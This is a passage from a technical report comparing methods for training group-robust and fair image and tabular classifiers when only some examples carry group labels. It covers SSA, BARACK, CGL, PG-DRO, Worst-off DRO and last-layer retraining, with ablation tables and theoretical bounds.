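Pseudo-labels with a fixed threshold clearly help the three common groups. For blond men, they raise recall by 6 points when there are more annotations but lower it by about 1 point when there are fewer. Self-confirmation would produce this pattern, since a predictor that starts out worse makes more mistakes for training to reinforce. Replacing the fixed threshold with group-wise thresholds raises recall for blond men by 7 to 8 points in both cases.

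With 5% of the annotations, however, the full method recognises fewer non-blond women and fewer blond women than a predictor that never uses the unannotated images. Weighting the recalls by group size gives an overall accuracy of about 90% for the supervised predictor, 94% with the fixed threshold and 88% with group-wise thresholds. A team that judged its predictor by average accuracy would therefore choose the fixed threshold over SSA's group-wise ones. The lower recall among blond women also reduces the precision of the blond-male pseudo-group, because blond women outnumber blond men by more than sixteen to one.

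These recalls are based on very few annotated blond men. The 10% sample contains 18 and the 5% sample contains 8, and half of each is used for training. SSA chooses the predictor's settings by its accuracy on the worst group, so with the smaller sample that choice can depend on four men, and recall can only change in steps of 25 points. The recall table doesn't show the spread between repeated runs. A gain of 7 points that appears at both sample sizes is fairly convincing, but the 1-point loss with a fixed threshold could easily be chance.

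A second ablation removed the three-way split and kept the group-wise thresholds. The table shows recall on whichever group came out worst.

| Dataset | Annotations | With split | Without split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10% of validation set | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| CelebA | 5% of validation set | 75.7% | 71.7% |
| Waterbirds | 10% of validation set | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds | 5% of validation set | 85.1% | 85.2% |

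On CelebA, the split matters about as much as the thresholds. With 10% of the annotations, group-wise thresholds without the split give about 76% recall for blond men, the same as a fixed threshold. On Waterbirds, the split makes almost no difference. The worst group there is landbirds on land, which is the largest group in the training set, so its errors can't come from being outnumbered by another group.

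Nam and colleagues write that splitting improves "downstream worst-group performance", but both ablations measure only the group predictor. They did not train final classifiers on pseudo-labels from the weaker predictors, so the ablations do not show how much the thresholds and the split add to final worst-group accuracy. A large gain in recall can produce a small gain in accuracy.

### Do the unannotated images help?

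Sohoni and colleagues provide the best evidence that they can. In BARACK-SSL, they replaced the supervised group predictor with FixMatch, still using the class to rule out impossible groups, and left the second stage as it was. They tested it on U-CIFAR10 with eight annotated training images per group, 80 in all:

| U-CIFAR10, 8 annotated training images per group | Predictor's recall on its worst group | Final worst-group accuracy |
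|---|---|---|
| Supervised predictor | 42.9% | 90.4% |
| FixMatch predictor | 83.7% | 94.0% |

Recall almost doubled, and the final classifier gained 3.6 points, about twice the standard deviation of the supervised version's results. The supervised version needed 32 annotated images per group to reach a similar accuracy (94.5%), so using unannotated images saved about three-quarters of the annotation work. With those 32 images, though, the supervised predictor's recall was only 67.9%, well below FixMatch's 83.7%, even though the final accuracy was about the same.

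There is also a theoretical argument. Let $m$ be the number of annotated examples, $n$ the total number of training examples and $q$ the share of the rarest group. Sohoni and colleagues bound how far the classifier's worst-group loss can exceed the lowest loss possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{supervised: } \frac{1}{q\sqrt{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{semi-supervised: } \frac{1}{q\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{qm}$$

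With 1,000 annotated examples out of 100,000, the supervised bound is $0.032/q$ and the semi-supervised one is $0.0042/q$, more than seven times smaller. The semi-supervised bound is smaller because training can use unannotated images to rule out candidate predictors. A good predictor should give the same answer for an image and a distorted copy of it, and checking this requires no annotations. The annotated images are then needed only to choose among the predictors that pass.

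The argument works only if some predictor can identify every group perfectly and the distortions leave the group unchanged. It also depends on the distorted copies, which SSA's loss does not use. If the distorted copy is identical to the original, every predictor gives consistent answers and the test eliminates none of them. The bound therefore supports FixMatch as a group predictor much more than it supports SSA.

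U-CIFAR10 is also an unusually favourable dataset for this comparison. Predicting the group there means recognising the original CIFAR-10 classes, the kind of task FixMatch became known for. Telling an airplane from a ship with eight examples of each is hard, so a supervised predictor has a lot of room to improve. Gender and background are easier to learn from a few examples. Sohoni and colleagues report BARACK-SSL results only on U-CIFAR10, and they call these experiments preliminary.

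The evidence that unannotated images help is weaker on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ghosal and Li compared a semi-supervised predictor like SSA's with a supervised one trained only on the annotated examples, with weighted sampling to compensate for unequal group sizes. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the final classifiers, trained with Group DRO on hard pseudo-labels.

| Annotations | Group predictor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
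|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of validation set | supervised | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| | semi-supervised | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Whole validation set | supervised | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| | semi-supervised | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The supervised predictor does slightly better with few annotations and slightly worse with many. One would expect the opposite, since unannotated images should be most useful when annotations are scarce. Self-confirmation could explain this, because a predictor with few annotations makes more early mistakes. But the differences are small. Nam and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA for SSA with 5% of the annotations, and both gaps in that setting are smaller than these.

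The comparison is probably not controlled either. The semi-supervised figures are identical to those Nam and colleagues published for SSA, so Ghosal and Li seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the method. Differences in code or tuning could account for a point in either direction. When Ghosal and Li trained the final classifier on group probabilities instead of hard labels, the supervised predictor did at least as well as the semi-supervised one in all four comparisons.

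This seems to conflict with the recall table, where the full version of SSA found far more blond men than a supervised predictor did. The difference may be partly because SSA's supervised loss is a plain average over the annotated images, so 4 blond men have very little effect on it beside 490 other people. Ghosal and Li's weighted sampling corrects for that, and so does the Group DRO loss in BARACK-Base. Balancing the annotated images may therefore achieve some of what the group-wise thresholds achieve with unannotated ones.

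BARACK-Base's results on CelebA support the same conclusion. Its predictor, trained on 32 annotated images per group, had a recall of 85.9% on its worst group, higher than SSA's 83.6% with about 1,990 annotations. BARACK-Base had 64 annotated blond men, half for training and half for validation, while SSA had 18. If hair colour is already known, a team could find 64 blond men by looking at about 1,100 blond faces, which is still fewer than the number of images SSA annotated. The comparison is imperfect because the two papers used different code and SSA's final classifier was more accurate on CelebA. Still, it suggests that searching for rare examples can be a better use of annotators' time than annotating a random sample and then using semi-supervised training.

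SSA also takes more computing time than BARACK-Base, whose predictor adds comparatively little. On a single graphics card, SSA's three predictors took 9 hours to train on Waterbirds, while the final classifier took 2.3 hours. On CelebA, the predictors took 6 hours and the final classifier took 12.

Pretrained encoders offer another way to bring in outside data. Nadir and colleagues criticise both SSA and BARACK for training a dedicated predictor without using what large pretrained models have already learned. Semi-supervised training may add little for an attribute that the encoder represents well, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds. It can add more for attributes like the rulers in the ISIC 2020 skin photographs, where Nadir and colleagues' prototypes did much worse, but neither SSA nor BARACK-SSL has results on that dataset.

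## Keeping the predictor's uncertainty in robust training

SSA and BARACK assign every training image to a definite group, regardless of the predictor's confidence. Two other methods are designed to avoid treating a doubtful prediction as certain. CGL (Confidence-based Group Label assignment) replaces it with a randomly drawn group, while PG-DRO (Probabilistic Group-DRO) lets one image count partly toward several groups.

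### Random labels for doubtful predictions

Jung and colleagues designed CGL for training fair classifiers when only some of the people in the data have a recorded gender or ethnicity. It has five steps:

1. Train a group predictor on 80% of the annotated examples. It sees the input but not the class.
2. On the other 20%, choose the confidence threshold that best separates right predictions from wrong ones, using the same counting rule as GroupCoOp.
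3. Give each unannotated example its predicted group if the confidence is above the threshold.
4. Otherwise, draw a group at random according to the group frequencies within the example's class.
5. Train the final classifier with any fairness method that needs group labels.

In CelebA, about 94% of blond people are women, so a blond face below the threshold has a 94% chance of being labelled "woman", regardless of which label the predictor scored higher.

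CGL aims to reduce the *equal-opportunity gap*, which is the difference in accuracy between groups that share a class. For a classifier $f$, a class $y$ and values $a$ and $a'$ of the attribute $A$, the gap is

$$\Delta_y = \max_{a,a'} \big|\,P(f(X)=y \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(f(X)=y \mid A=a', Y=y)\,\big|$$

If a classifier recognises 95% of blond women as blond but only 60% of blond men, the gap is 35 points. A classifier that is equally inaccurate for both groups has no gap, so Jung and colleagues considered only settings that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of ordinary training, or 90% on one small dataset. For each method, they chose the settings with the smallest gap.

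### Why a random label can beat the most probable one

Jung and colleagues' first proposition is about how much a single doubtful example distorts the estimated gap. Take a class with two groups. Let $\pi$ be the share of the class that belongs to group 1, and let $p$ be the true probability that the example belongs to group 1, given its input and class. Apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the label, the example contributes

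$$\frac{p}{\pi} - \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}$$

to the difference between the two groups. If $p$ is above one half, a hard label replaces it with 1, so the contribution becomes $1/\pi$. A random draw replaces it with $\pi$ on average, and the contribution becomes zero. A little algebra shows that zero is closer to the truth than $1/\pi$ whenever

$$p < \frac{1+\pi}{2}$$

With two groups of equal size, the limit is 75%. A prediction that is right 70% of the time therefore distorts the gap more than a random label does, even though the random label is right only 50% of the time.

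The limit changes when the groups are unequal. Among blond faces, it is 97% for the label "woman" and 53% for the label "man". By this reasoning, one should keep a 60% prediction of "man" and discard a 90% prediction of "woman". CGL can't do both, because it has a single threshold for all groups. The proof also assumes that the group shares stay at their true values, although hard labels change them. In theory, keeping $p$ itself is better than using either kind of label, because it makes the contribution exact. PG-DRO is built on that idea.

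By the second proposition, giving an example a random group label amounts to dropping the fairness constraint for it. With $p = \pi$, the contribution is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the example does not affect which group appears to be doing worse. It still helps to train the classifier, because its class label is correct.

### CGL on faces and tabular data

Jung and colleagues combined CGL with three fairness methods. MFD penalises differences between the groups in the network's internal features, FairHSIC penalises statistical dependence between those features and the group labels, and LBC adjusts the weights of the training examples. The main dataset was UTKFace, where the task is to sort more than 20,000 photographs of faces into three age ranges and the group attribute is ethnicity, with four values. The table shows the results for MFD when 10% of the training images had group annotations, and reports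 the gap for the class where it was largest.

| Group labels | Accuracy | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% annotated, other images left out | 74% | 36.00 points |
| 10% annotated, the rest random | 82% | 37.25 points |
| 10% annotated, the rest predicted | 79% | 35.75 points |
| 10% annotated, the rest from CGL | 82% | 27.25 points |
| All annotated | 81% | 24.00 points |

Hard predictions were barely better than random labels, while CGL came close to full annotation. CGL beat hard predictions by 8.5 points, well above the standard deviations of 2.8 points for CGL and 4.5 for hard predictions.

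CGL achieved this with less accurate labels. The predictor labelled 77.7% of the images correctly, and replacing its doubtful predictions with random groups lowered that to 75.2%. This loss was expected with four possible groups. As the first proposition suggests, labels that are more accurate on average can still distort the gap more.

The other two fairness methods gained much less on UTKFace. With 10% of the labels, CGL reduced the gap from 33.5 to 32.5 points for FairHSIC and from 36.5 to 34.0 points for LBC. Both changes are smaller than the standard deviation of the hard-label or the CGL results.

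The results on CelebA are mixed. Jung and colleagues tried four annotation levels, from 25% down to 1%. CGL had a smaller gap than hard labels at every level with MFD and LBC, but hard labels did better at three of the four levels with FairHSIC. With 10% of the labels, for example, FairHSIC had a gap of 13.6 points with hard labels and 17.2 with CGL. I would not read much into differences of a few points, because these are averages of only two runs and some of the numbers are strange. LBC, for instance, had a smaller gap with CGL and 1% of the labels (16.4 points) than with all the true labels (23.6 points).

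For tabular data, Jung and colleagues used COMPAS, which covers about 5,000 criminal defendants. The task is to predict who will reoffend, and the groups are Caucasian and non-Caucasian. With 10% of the group labels, CGL reduced the gap from 15.6 to 13.6 points for MFD and from 16.5 to 14.4 for FairHSIC. Full annotation gave 7.2 and 9.7, so most of the shortfall remained. A fourth method, adversarial debiasing, trains the classifier so that a second network cannot recover the group. Its gap was smaller with CGL than with hard labels when 10% of the group labels were available (13.2 against 19.6), but larger with 25% (18.0 against 14.0). They attribute this instability to the method's sensitivity to wrong group labels.

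Two further experiments on UTKFace help explain CGL's success with MFD. When Jung and colleagues varied the threshold, an intermediate value did better than keeping all the predictions or none, and the held-out rule chose a value near the best. They also built an artificial predictor that was as accurate as the real one but made mistakes at random. Its labels led to a much smaller gap than the real predictor's hard labels, and CGL did about as well as this artificial predictor. The real predictor's errors were therefore harmful because of which images it mislabelled, and CGL removed much of that pattern.

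CGL can also use a second dataset that has no group labels. Jung and colleagues added 73,377 faces from FairFace to the fully annotated UTKFace images. The gap for MFD fell from 25.0 to 19.5 points, and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.4%. However, training on the larger dataset without a fairness method also narrowed the gap, from 39.0 points to 24.0, so much of the benefit evidently comes from having more images.

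### Random labels in a worst-group loss

The second proposition relies on subtraction, and Group DRO does not subtract one group's loss from another's. Suppose we know the gender of 1,000 blond people, 900 women and 100 men, and a classifier gets 5% of the women and 40% of the men wrong. We then add 1,000 blond people from the same population whose gender is unknown. The classifier gets 8.5% of them wrong, the average for the class. If we draw their groups at random in the ratio of nine women to one man, the error rates become:

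| Data | Women | Men | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gender only | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 40% |
| With random labels added | 6.75% | 24.25% | 17.5 points | 24.25% |

The gap has halved because half of the images now have random labels. A fairness penalty twice as strong would have the same effect as before, so the proposition holds up to a scale factor. The worst-group loss has no such remedy. If a share $\rho$ of the men's pseudo-group has random labels, its mean loss is

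$$(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{men}} + \rho\,L_{\text{class}}$$

where $L_{\text{men}}$ is the true men's loss and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the average loss of the class. Most of the class is women, so minimising this mixture gives the women back some of the weight that Group DRO was supposed to move to the men.

One can see the same thing by splitting the larger of two losses into an average and a gap:

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} + \frac{|L_1-L_2|}{2}$$

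This is the two-group case of a formula that *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses to connect robust optimisation with fairness penalties. In the example, the worst-group error starts at 40, the sum of an average term of 22.5 and a gap term of 17.5. Randomly labelled images add nothing to the gap but still count in the average, so random labels halve the gap term to 8.75 and pull the average term down to 15.5, towards the class average.

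Group DRO compares groups from all classes, so a blond men's pseudo-group with an apparent error rate of 24% would lose priority to a non-blond group at 30%, even though the men's true error rate is 40%. Drawing pseudo-labels at random also hides members of the rare group. In CelebA, a blond man whose predicted gender is uncertain has a 94% chance of being assigned to the women's group, and these men may be the most useful for training. Leaving uncertain images out of every group mean would prevent the dilution but discard their class labels.

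This matters more when more images fall below the threshold. GroupCoOp also assigns random attributes to uncertain images, and its results were still close to those with true labels, but a predictor trained on fewer annotations would be uncertain about more images.

### PG-DRO and the hundred blond faces

Instead of drawing one group at random, Ghosal and Li use the predicted probabilities as weights. Let $\hat{q}_i(g)$ be the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. It is zero for every group from another class. PG-DRO minimises

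$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{q}_i(g)\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde{n}_g}} \right\}, \qquad \tilde{n}_g = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{q}_i(g)$$

The sum $\tilde{n}_g$ acts as the group's size, though it need not be a whole number. The last term, from Sagawa and colleagues' work on Group DRO, gives small groups extra priority because a network's training loss on a few examples is usually a poor guide to its loss on new ones. The constant $C$ sets the strength of this correction. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective matches that of Group DRO with hard labels.

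If 100 blond faces each have a 10% chance of being male, the expected number of men is ten. Hard labels put all 100 faces in the women's group, because each is more likely to be a woman's, and so mislabel ten men on average. Soft labels assign a tenth of each face to the men's group, which gives that group a total weight of ten, matching the expected number.

The count is only half of what Group DRO needs. It also needs the men's mean loss, and soft labels recover this too if the probabilities are exact. Let $G$ be the true group. The group's true mean loss is

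$$R_g = \frac{E\big[\mathbb{1}\{G=g\}\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]}{P(G=g)}$$

Once the input $x$ and the class $y$ are fixed, the loss is a fixed number, and only the group remains uncertain. Averaging over the group gives

$$E\big[\mathbb{1}\{G=g\}\,\ell(f(X),Y) \mid x, y\big] = P(g \mid x, y)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

Averaging this over all inputs and classes gives the numerator of $R_g$. The same step without the loss gives the denominator, so

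$$R_g = \frac{E\big[P(g \mid X,Y)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]}{E\big[P(g \mid X,Y)\big]}$$

For a large sample, this approaches the weighted mean that PG-DRO computes, apart from the correction term. Hard labels replace $P(g \mid x,y)$ with 0 or 1, which generally changes both the numerator and the denominator.

### When the probabilities leave something out

Lending regulators face a similar problem when they need to compare loan approval rates by race but lenders have not recorded it. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) analysed what happens when the regulator estimates race from other information, such as an address. In one of their examples, a rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves everyone. A poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B, and the lender approves no one. The true approval rates are 70% for A and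 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. Hard labels assign everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood, which makes the gap appear to be 100 points. Soft labels give the correct rates for both groups.

Soft labels work here because race makes no difference to approval within a neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a large sample, the error in the soft estimate for group $u$ is

$$-\,\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}\{A=u\},\,Y \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=u)}$$

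In this formula, $Y$ is the outcome, such as approval, and $Z$ is the information the predictor uses. The error is zero if group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same $Z$. They were related in data on about 17 million mortgage applications, where White applicants usually had higher approval rates than Black or Hispanic applicants from the same census tract. Soft labels therefore understated the racial gap. Hard labels overstated it.

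The same thing can happen in training. Suppose the 100 blond faces include ten men with a loss of 2.0 each and 90 women with a loss of 0.2 each. If the predictor gives every face a 10% probability of being male, it is perfectly calibrated, and the soft labels add up to the right number of men. But every face has the same weight in the men's mean loss, so that mean is 0.38 instead of 2.0. The women's mean is also 0.38, so group DRO would use equal losses for the two groups, although the men's true loss is ten times the women's.

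This cannot happen on average with exact probabilities, which use everything in the image that could affect the loss. It can happen when the classifier responds to something the predictor misses, such as a faint beard. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that PG-DRO uses the true group losses.

PG-DRO's predictor departs from exact probabilities in two known ways. It uses only the input, and PG-DRO adds the class afterwards. This hardly matters if a photograph shows a person's gender and hair colour clearly. If both are hard to make out, a predictor without the class should fall back on the overall proportion of men in CelebA, which is 42%, even though only about 6% of the people labelled "blond" are men.

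The weighted sampling in the predictor's training also distorts the probabilities. If it makes blond men as common as blond women, a face that should have a 10% probability of being male gets about 64%. For the 100 blond faces, soft labels would then give a total of 64 men instead of ten, which is still closer than the 100 men that hard labels would give. The frequency adjustment in BARACK-Base could correct this distortion if it used the frequencies of the full training set.

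Overconfidence also makes soft labels more like hard ones, because it pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. In Jung and colleagues' experiments on UTKFace, more than 65% of the group predictions had a confidence above 0.9, which they attributed to training without calibration.

### Soft labels against hard labels

The derivation guarantees nothing for probabilities this rough, so the case for PG-DRO depends on experiments. Ghosal and Li compared soft and hard labels for three kinds of group predictor: the supervised one just described, a semi-supervised one like SSA's, and CLIP with written descriptions of the attribute values. The table gives the final classifier's worst-group accuracy.

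| Predictor | Annotations | Waterbirds, hard | Waterbirds, soft | CelebA, hard | CelebA, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | whole validation set | 88.0% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.5% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Semi-supervised | whole validation set | 89.0% | 91.0% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 5% of validation set | 87.1% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
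| CLIP | none | 87.6% | 89.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% |

Soft labels did better in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the tenth, which used CelebA, the semi-supervised predictor and the whole validation set. The average gain was 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 points on CelebA. Standard deviations for PG-DRO were between 0.5 and 0.8 points on Waterbirds and around 1 point on CelebA, so the Waterbirds result is fairly convincing and the CelebA result less so. The supervised comparisons deserve more weight, because the semi-supervised hard-label results are probably SSA's published figures.

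If soft labels help by preserving the predictor's uncertainty, they should help most when it has the fewest annotations. This was true on CelebA, where they added 1.9 and 1.1 points for the two predictors with 5% of the annotations, compared with 1.4 and zero with the whole validation set. On Waterbirds, the supervised predictor showed the opposite, gaining 1.7 points with 5% of the annotations and 3.0 with all of them. CLIP was the least accurate at identifying waterbirds on land, at 83.9% compared with 92.8% for the supervised predictor with all the annotations, but it gained only 1.8 points.

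The correction term may explain part of the gain from soft labels. On Waterbirds, setting $C$ to 2 instead of 0 raised PG-DRO's worst-group accuracy by 5.1 points, more than any gain from soft labels. The term depends on $\tilde{n}_g$, which soft labels also change, so the two effects are hard to separate. Tuning $C$ slightly more carefully for one method than for another could also produce a gap of a point or two.

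CLIP's probabilities are also rather arbitrary. Ghosal and Li compute them by dividing CLIP's similarity scores by a temperature $T$ and applying a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If an image has a similarity of 0.25 to the description of water and 0.22 to that of land, the probability of water is 95% at a temperature of 0.01 and 57% at 0.1. The hard label is "water" in both cases, but the soft label depends heavily on the choice of temperature.

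### A synthetic test with two features

Ghosal and Li also ran an experiment on artificial data, where the true structure is known. Each of the 4,000 training points has a class $y$ and a spurious attribute $e$, both equal to 1 or −1, and the two agree for 95% of the points. The classifier sees two numbers:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\, 0.5), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(e,\, 0.05)$$

The second number in each bracket is the variance. The feature $z_{\text{inv}}$ is informative about the class but noisy, while $z_e$ reveals the spurious attribute very clearly, so a classifier tends to rely on $z_e$. The group predictor learned from 100 annotated points. The final classifier reached 82.8% worst-group accuracy and 92.1% average accuracy with the predictor's hard labels, and 90.8% and 94.4% with its soft labels.

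This eight-point gain is far larger than any on the real datasets and close to the most that any method could achieve. A classifier that used only $z_{\text{inv}}$, with a threshold at zero, would be about 92.1% accurate in every group, and no classifier can have higher worst-group accuracy.

Unlike the Waterbirds images with mixed backgrounds that motivate PG-DRO, the synthetic points are almost never ambiguous. The two values of $z_e$ are so far apart, compared with the noise, that splitting at zero would identify the attribute correctly for all but a few points in a million. Exact probabilities would be very close to 0 or 1, so soft and hard labels would give the same result. The predictor made mistakes because it was trained on few annotated examples, and Ghosal and Li's plots show that its predictions were least certain for points from the minority groups. Soft labels helped here by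 limiting the damage from a poorly trained predictor, and predictors are usually poorly trained when a team can afford only a few annotations.

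## Doing without predicted group labels

SSA, CGL and PG-DRO all predict group labels, though they differ in how much they rely on them. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) avoids this step. When the groups are genders or ethnicities, some labels are missing because people chose not to give them. Predicting those labels either reveals what people wanted to keep private or assigns them to the wrong group. Someone could also obtain the predictions and misuse them. These privacy concerns don't apply to datasets whose groups are image backgrounds, such as land and water.

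Their other two objections are more general: any errors in the first model carry over into the second, and the first model has its own settings to tune. Lokhande and colleagues were discussing JTT and EIIL, but *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) makes the same complaint about the extra settings in SSA.

### Training against the worst assignment

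Lokhande and colleagues' method, Worst-off DRO, works as follows:

1. Use the annotated examples to estimate each group's share of the data, $\bar{p}_g$.
2. Consider every way of assigning the unannotated examples to groups that keeps each group's overall share within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of $\bar{p}_g$. Annotated examples keep their true groups.
3. Find the assignment that gives the current classifier the highest worst-group loss.
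4. Take a gradient step to lower that loss, then go back to step 3.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted assignments, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\hat{g}\in\mathcal{C}} \max_g \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\{\hat{g}_i=g\}\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\{\hat{g}_i=g\}}$$

The only difference from Group DRO is the extra maximum over assignments. There are too many assignments to check one by one, so Lokhande and colleagues let an example belong partly to several groups and replace each group's size with its estimated share. Step 3 then becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The solution puts the highest-loss examples into groups with a large Group DRO weight and a small estimated share.

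Take six blond faces, three of them annotated:

| Face | Gender | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 0.2 |
| 2 | woman | 0.4 |
| 3 | man | 0.4 |
| 4 | unknown | 0.1 |
| 5 | unknown | 1.2 |
| 6 | unknown | 1.6 |

Two-thirds of the annotated faces are women, so the estimate for all six is four women and two men. With a tolerance of zero, exactly one of the three unknown faces must be a man, which leaves three possible assignments:

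| Assumed man | Women's mean loss | Men's mean loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 4 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Face 5 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Face 6 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Worst-off DRO uses the last row and trains the classifier to reduce a loss of 1.00. If face 5 is really the man, the true worst-group loss is only 0.80. The method put face 6 in the men's group only because its loss was high, regardless of whether it looks like a man's face. A blond woman in a badly lit photograph could end up there in the same way.

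A larger tolerance makes the overestimate worse. If the men's share can differ from the estimate by one-sixth, there can be three men. In the worst assignment, faces 5 and 6 are then both men, and the loss rises to 1.07.

### When the bound holds

In the example, the worst-off loss can't be lower than the true one, because the method considers the true assignment along with the others. The same is true for any classifier, as long as the true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$. Lowering the worst-off loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss that Group DRO would minimise if it had every true group label.

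The true assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$ if the estimated shares are close enough to the real ones. Let $K$ be the number of annotated examples, and split the tolerance into two parts, $\epsilon$ for random variation in the full dataset and $\delta$ for random variation in the annotated sample. Lokhande and colleagues show that $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true assignment with a probability of at least

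$$1 - 2e^{-2N\epsilon^2} - 2e^{-2K\delta^2}$$

They annotated 508 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a total tolerance of 7 points, the formula gives about 80%. However, their proof covers only one group's share. For all four groups at once, the same argument guarantees only about 20%.

A tolerance of 7 points is also very large for a rare group. It could allow assignments that put several hundred images in the waterbirds-on-land group instead of 56. Lokhande and colleagues got similar accuracy with tolerances up to 1 point and lower accuracy with larger ones. At 1 point, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

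The real sampling error is smaller than this conservative formula gives. With 508 random annotations, the standard error is about half a percentage point for waterbirds on land and 2 points for landbirds on land, so a tolerance of 1 point would still exclude the true assignment fairly often. Lokhande and colleagues say they computed the shares from the training dataset. If they used all of its hidden group labels, the true assignment would satisfy even a tolerance of zero, but a real project wouldn't have those labels.

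The guarantee also requires group labels to be *missing completely at random*, meaning that the chance of a missing label doesn't depend on the person's group or anything else about them. Suppose a dataset is half men and half women, and 60% of the women but only 20% of the men disclose their gender. The annotated set is then 75% women. Worst-off DRO would search over assignments in which about a quarter of the people are men, and would exclude the true assignment unless the tolerance was at least 25 percentage points.

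This is a serious problem for the privacy argument, because people who withhold their gender or ethnicity are unlikely to be a random sample. Lokhande and colleagues suggest allowing a larger tolerance or correcting the shares with other recorded information that predicts who leaves the question blank. The Waterbirds validation set would cause the same problem, because waterbirds on land make up 11% of it, about nine times their share of the training set.

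### How well Worst-off DRO works

Lokhande and colleagues compared methods on four datasets with about 10% of the training examples annotated. Two of these datasets are new to this report. Group CMNIST contains handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the usual link between digit and colour reversed in the minority group. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The table shows accuracy on the minority group, averaged over three runs.

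| Method | Waterbirds | Group CMNIST | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Training on high-loss examples, no group labels | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO on the annotated examples only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-off DRO | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
| Group DRO with all group labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Worst-off DRO did at least as well as every other method that lacked the full labels. But it closed only 22% of the gap between ERM and fully labelled Group DRO on Waterbirds, 21% on Adult and 11% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, it did no better than a method that uses no group labels. It closed 70% of the gap on Group CMNIST, though Group DRO trained on the annotated examples alone achieved most of that improvement.

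On Waterbirds, Worst-off DRO was 18 points behind fully labelled Group DRO, while BARACK-Base came within 1.3 points of it. These results support Sohoni and colleagues' suspicion that the bound was too loose.

Part of that difference comes from how the two papers set up their experiments. The random sample of 508 Waterbirds images contained only five waterbirds on land, while BARACK-Base trained its predictor on 32. Lokhande and colleagues also chose settings differently, taking the five with the best overall accuracy and then picking the one with the best minority-group accuracy. This probably lowered all the scores in the table, including the 83% for fully labelled Group DRO.

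Some of the looseness in the bound looks avoidable. The published conditions on $\mathcal{C}$ don't require an example's group to match its class, so the worst assignment can put a landbird among the waterbirds on land. Excluding such assignments would tighten the bound and require no predictions, because the class labels are known.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to avoid predicting groups is to train the classifier directly on the annotated examples. There are usually too few of them to train a whole network, but *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that retraining only the last layer is enough. This layer chooses a class using weighted sums of the features in an image's embedding. The paper showed that an ERM network can have good features for recognising birds even when its last layer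 relies too heavily on the background.

They tested ERM networks on the usual Waterbirds images and on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When they removed all minority-group images from training, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the other two had learned to recognise birds almost as well.

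Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. From the annotated set, take every example in the smallest group and an equal number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set. Repeat with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

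For two classes, labelled $y_i = \pm 1$, step 4 is a logistic regression on the features $\phi(x_i)$ of the $n$ selected examples:

$$\min_{v,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(v^\top\phi(x_i)+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$$

The penalty $\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1$ pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while a balanced selection from the Waterbirds validation set has only 532 images. Kirichenko and colleagues tuned only one setting, the penalty strength $\lambda$.

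DFR also copes better than Worst-off DRO when some groups disclose more often than others. If women report their gender three times as often as men, step 3 discards the extra women. The men who report their gender must still resemble those who don't, but DFR does not require knowing what share of the data is male.

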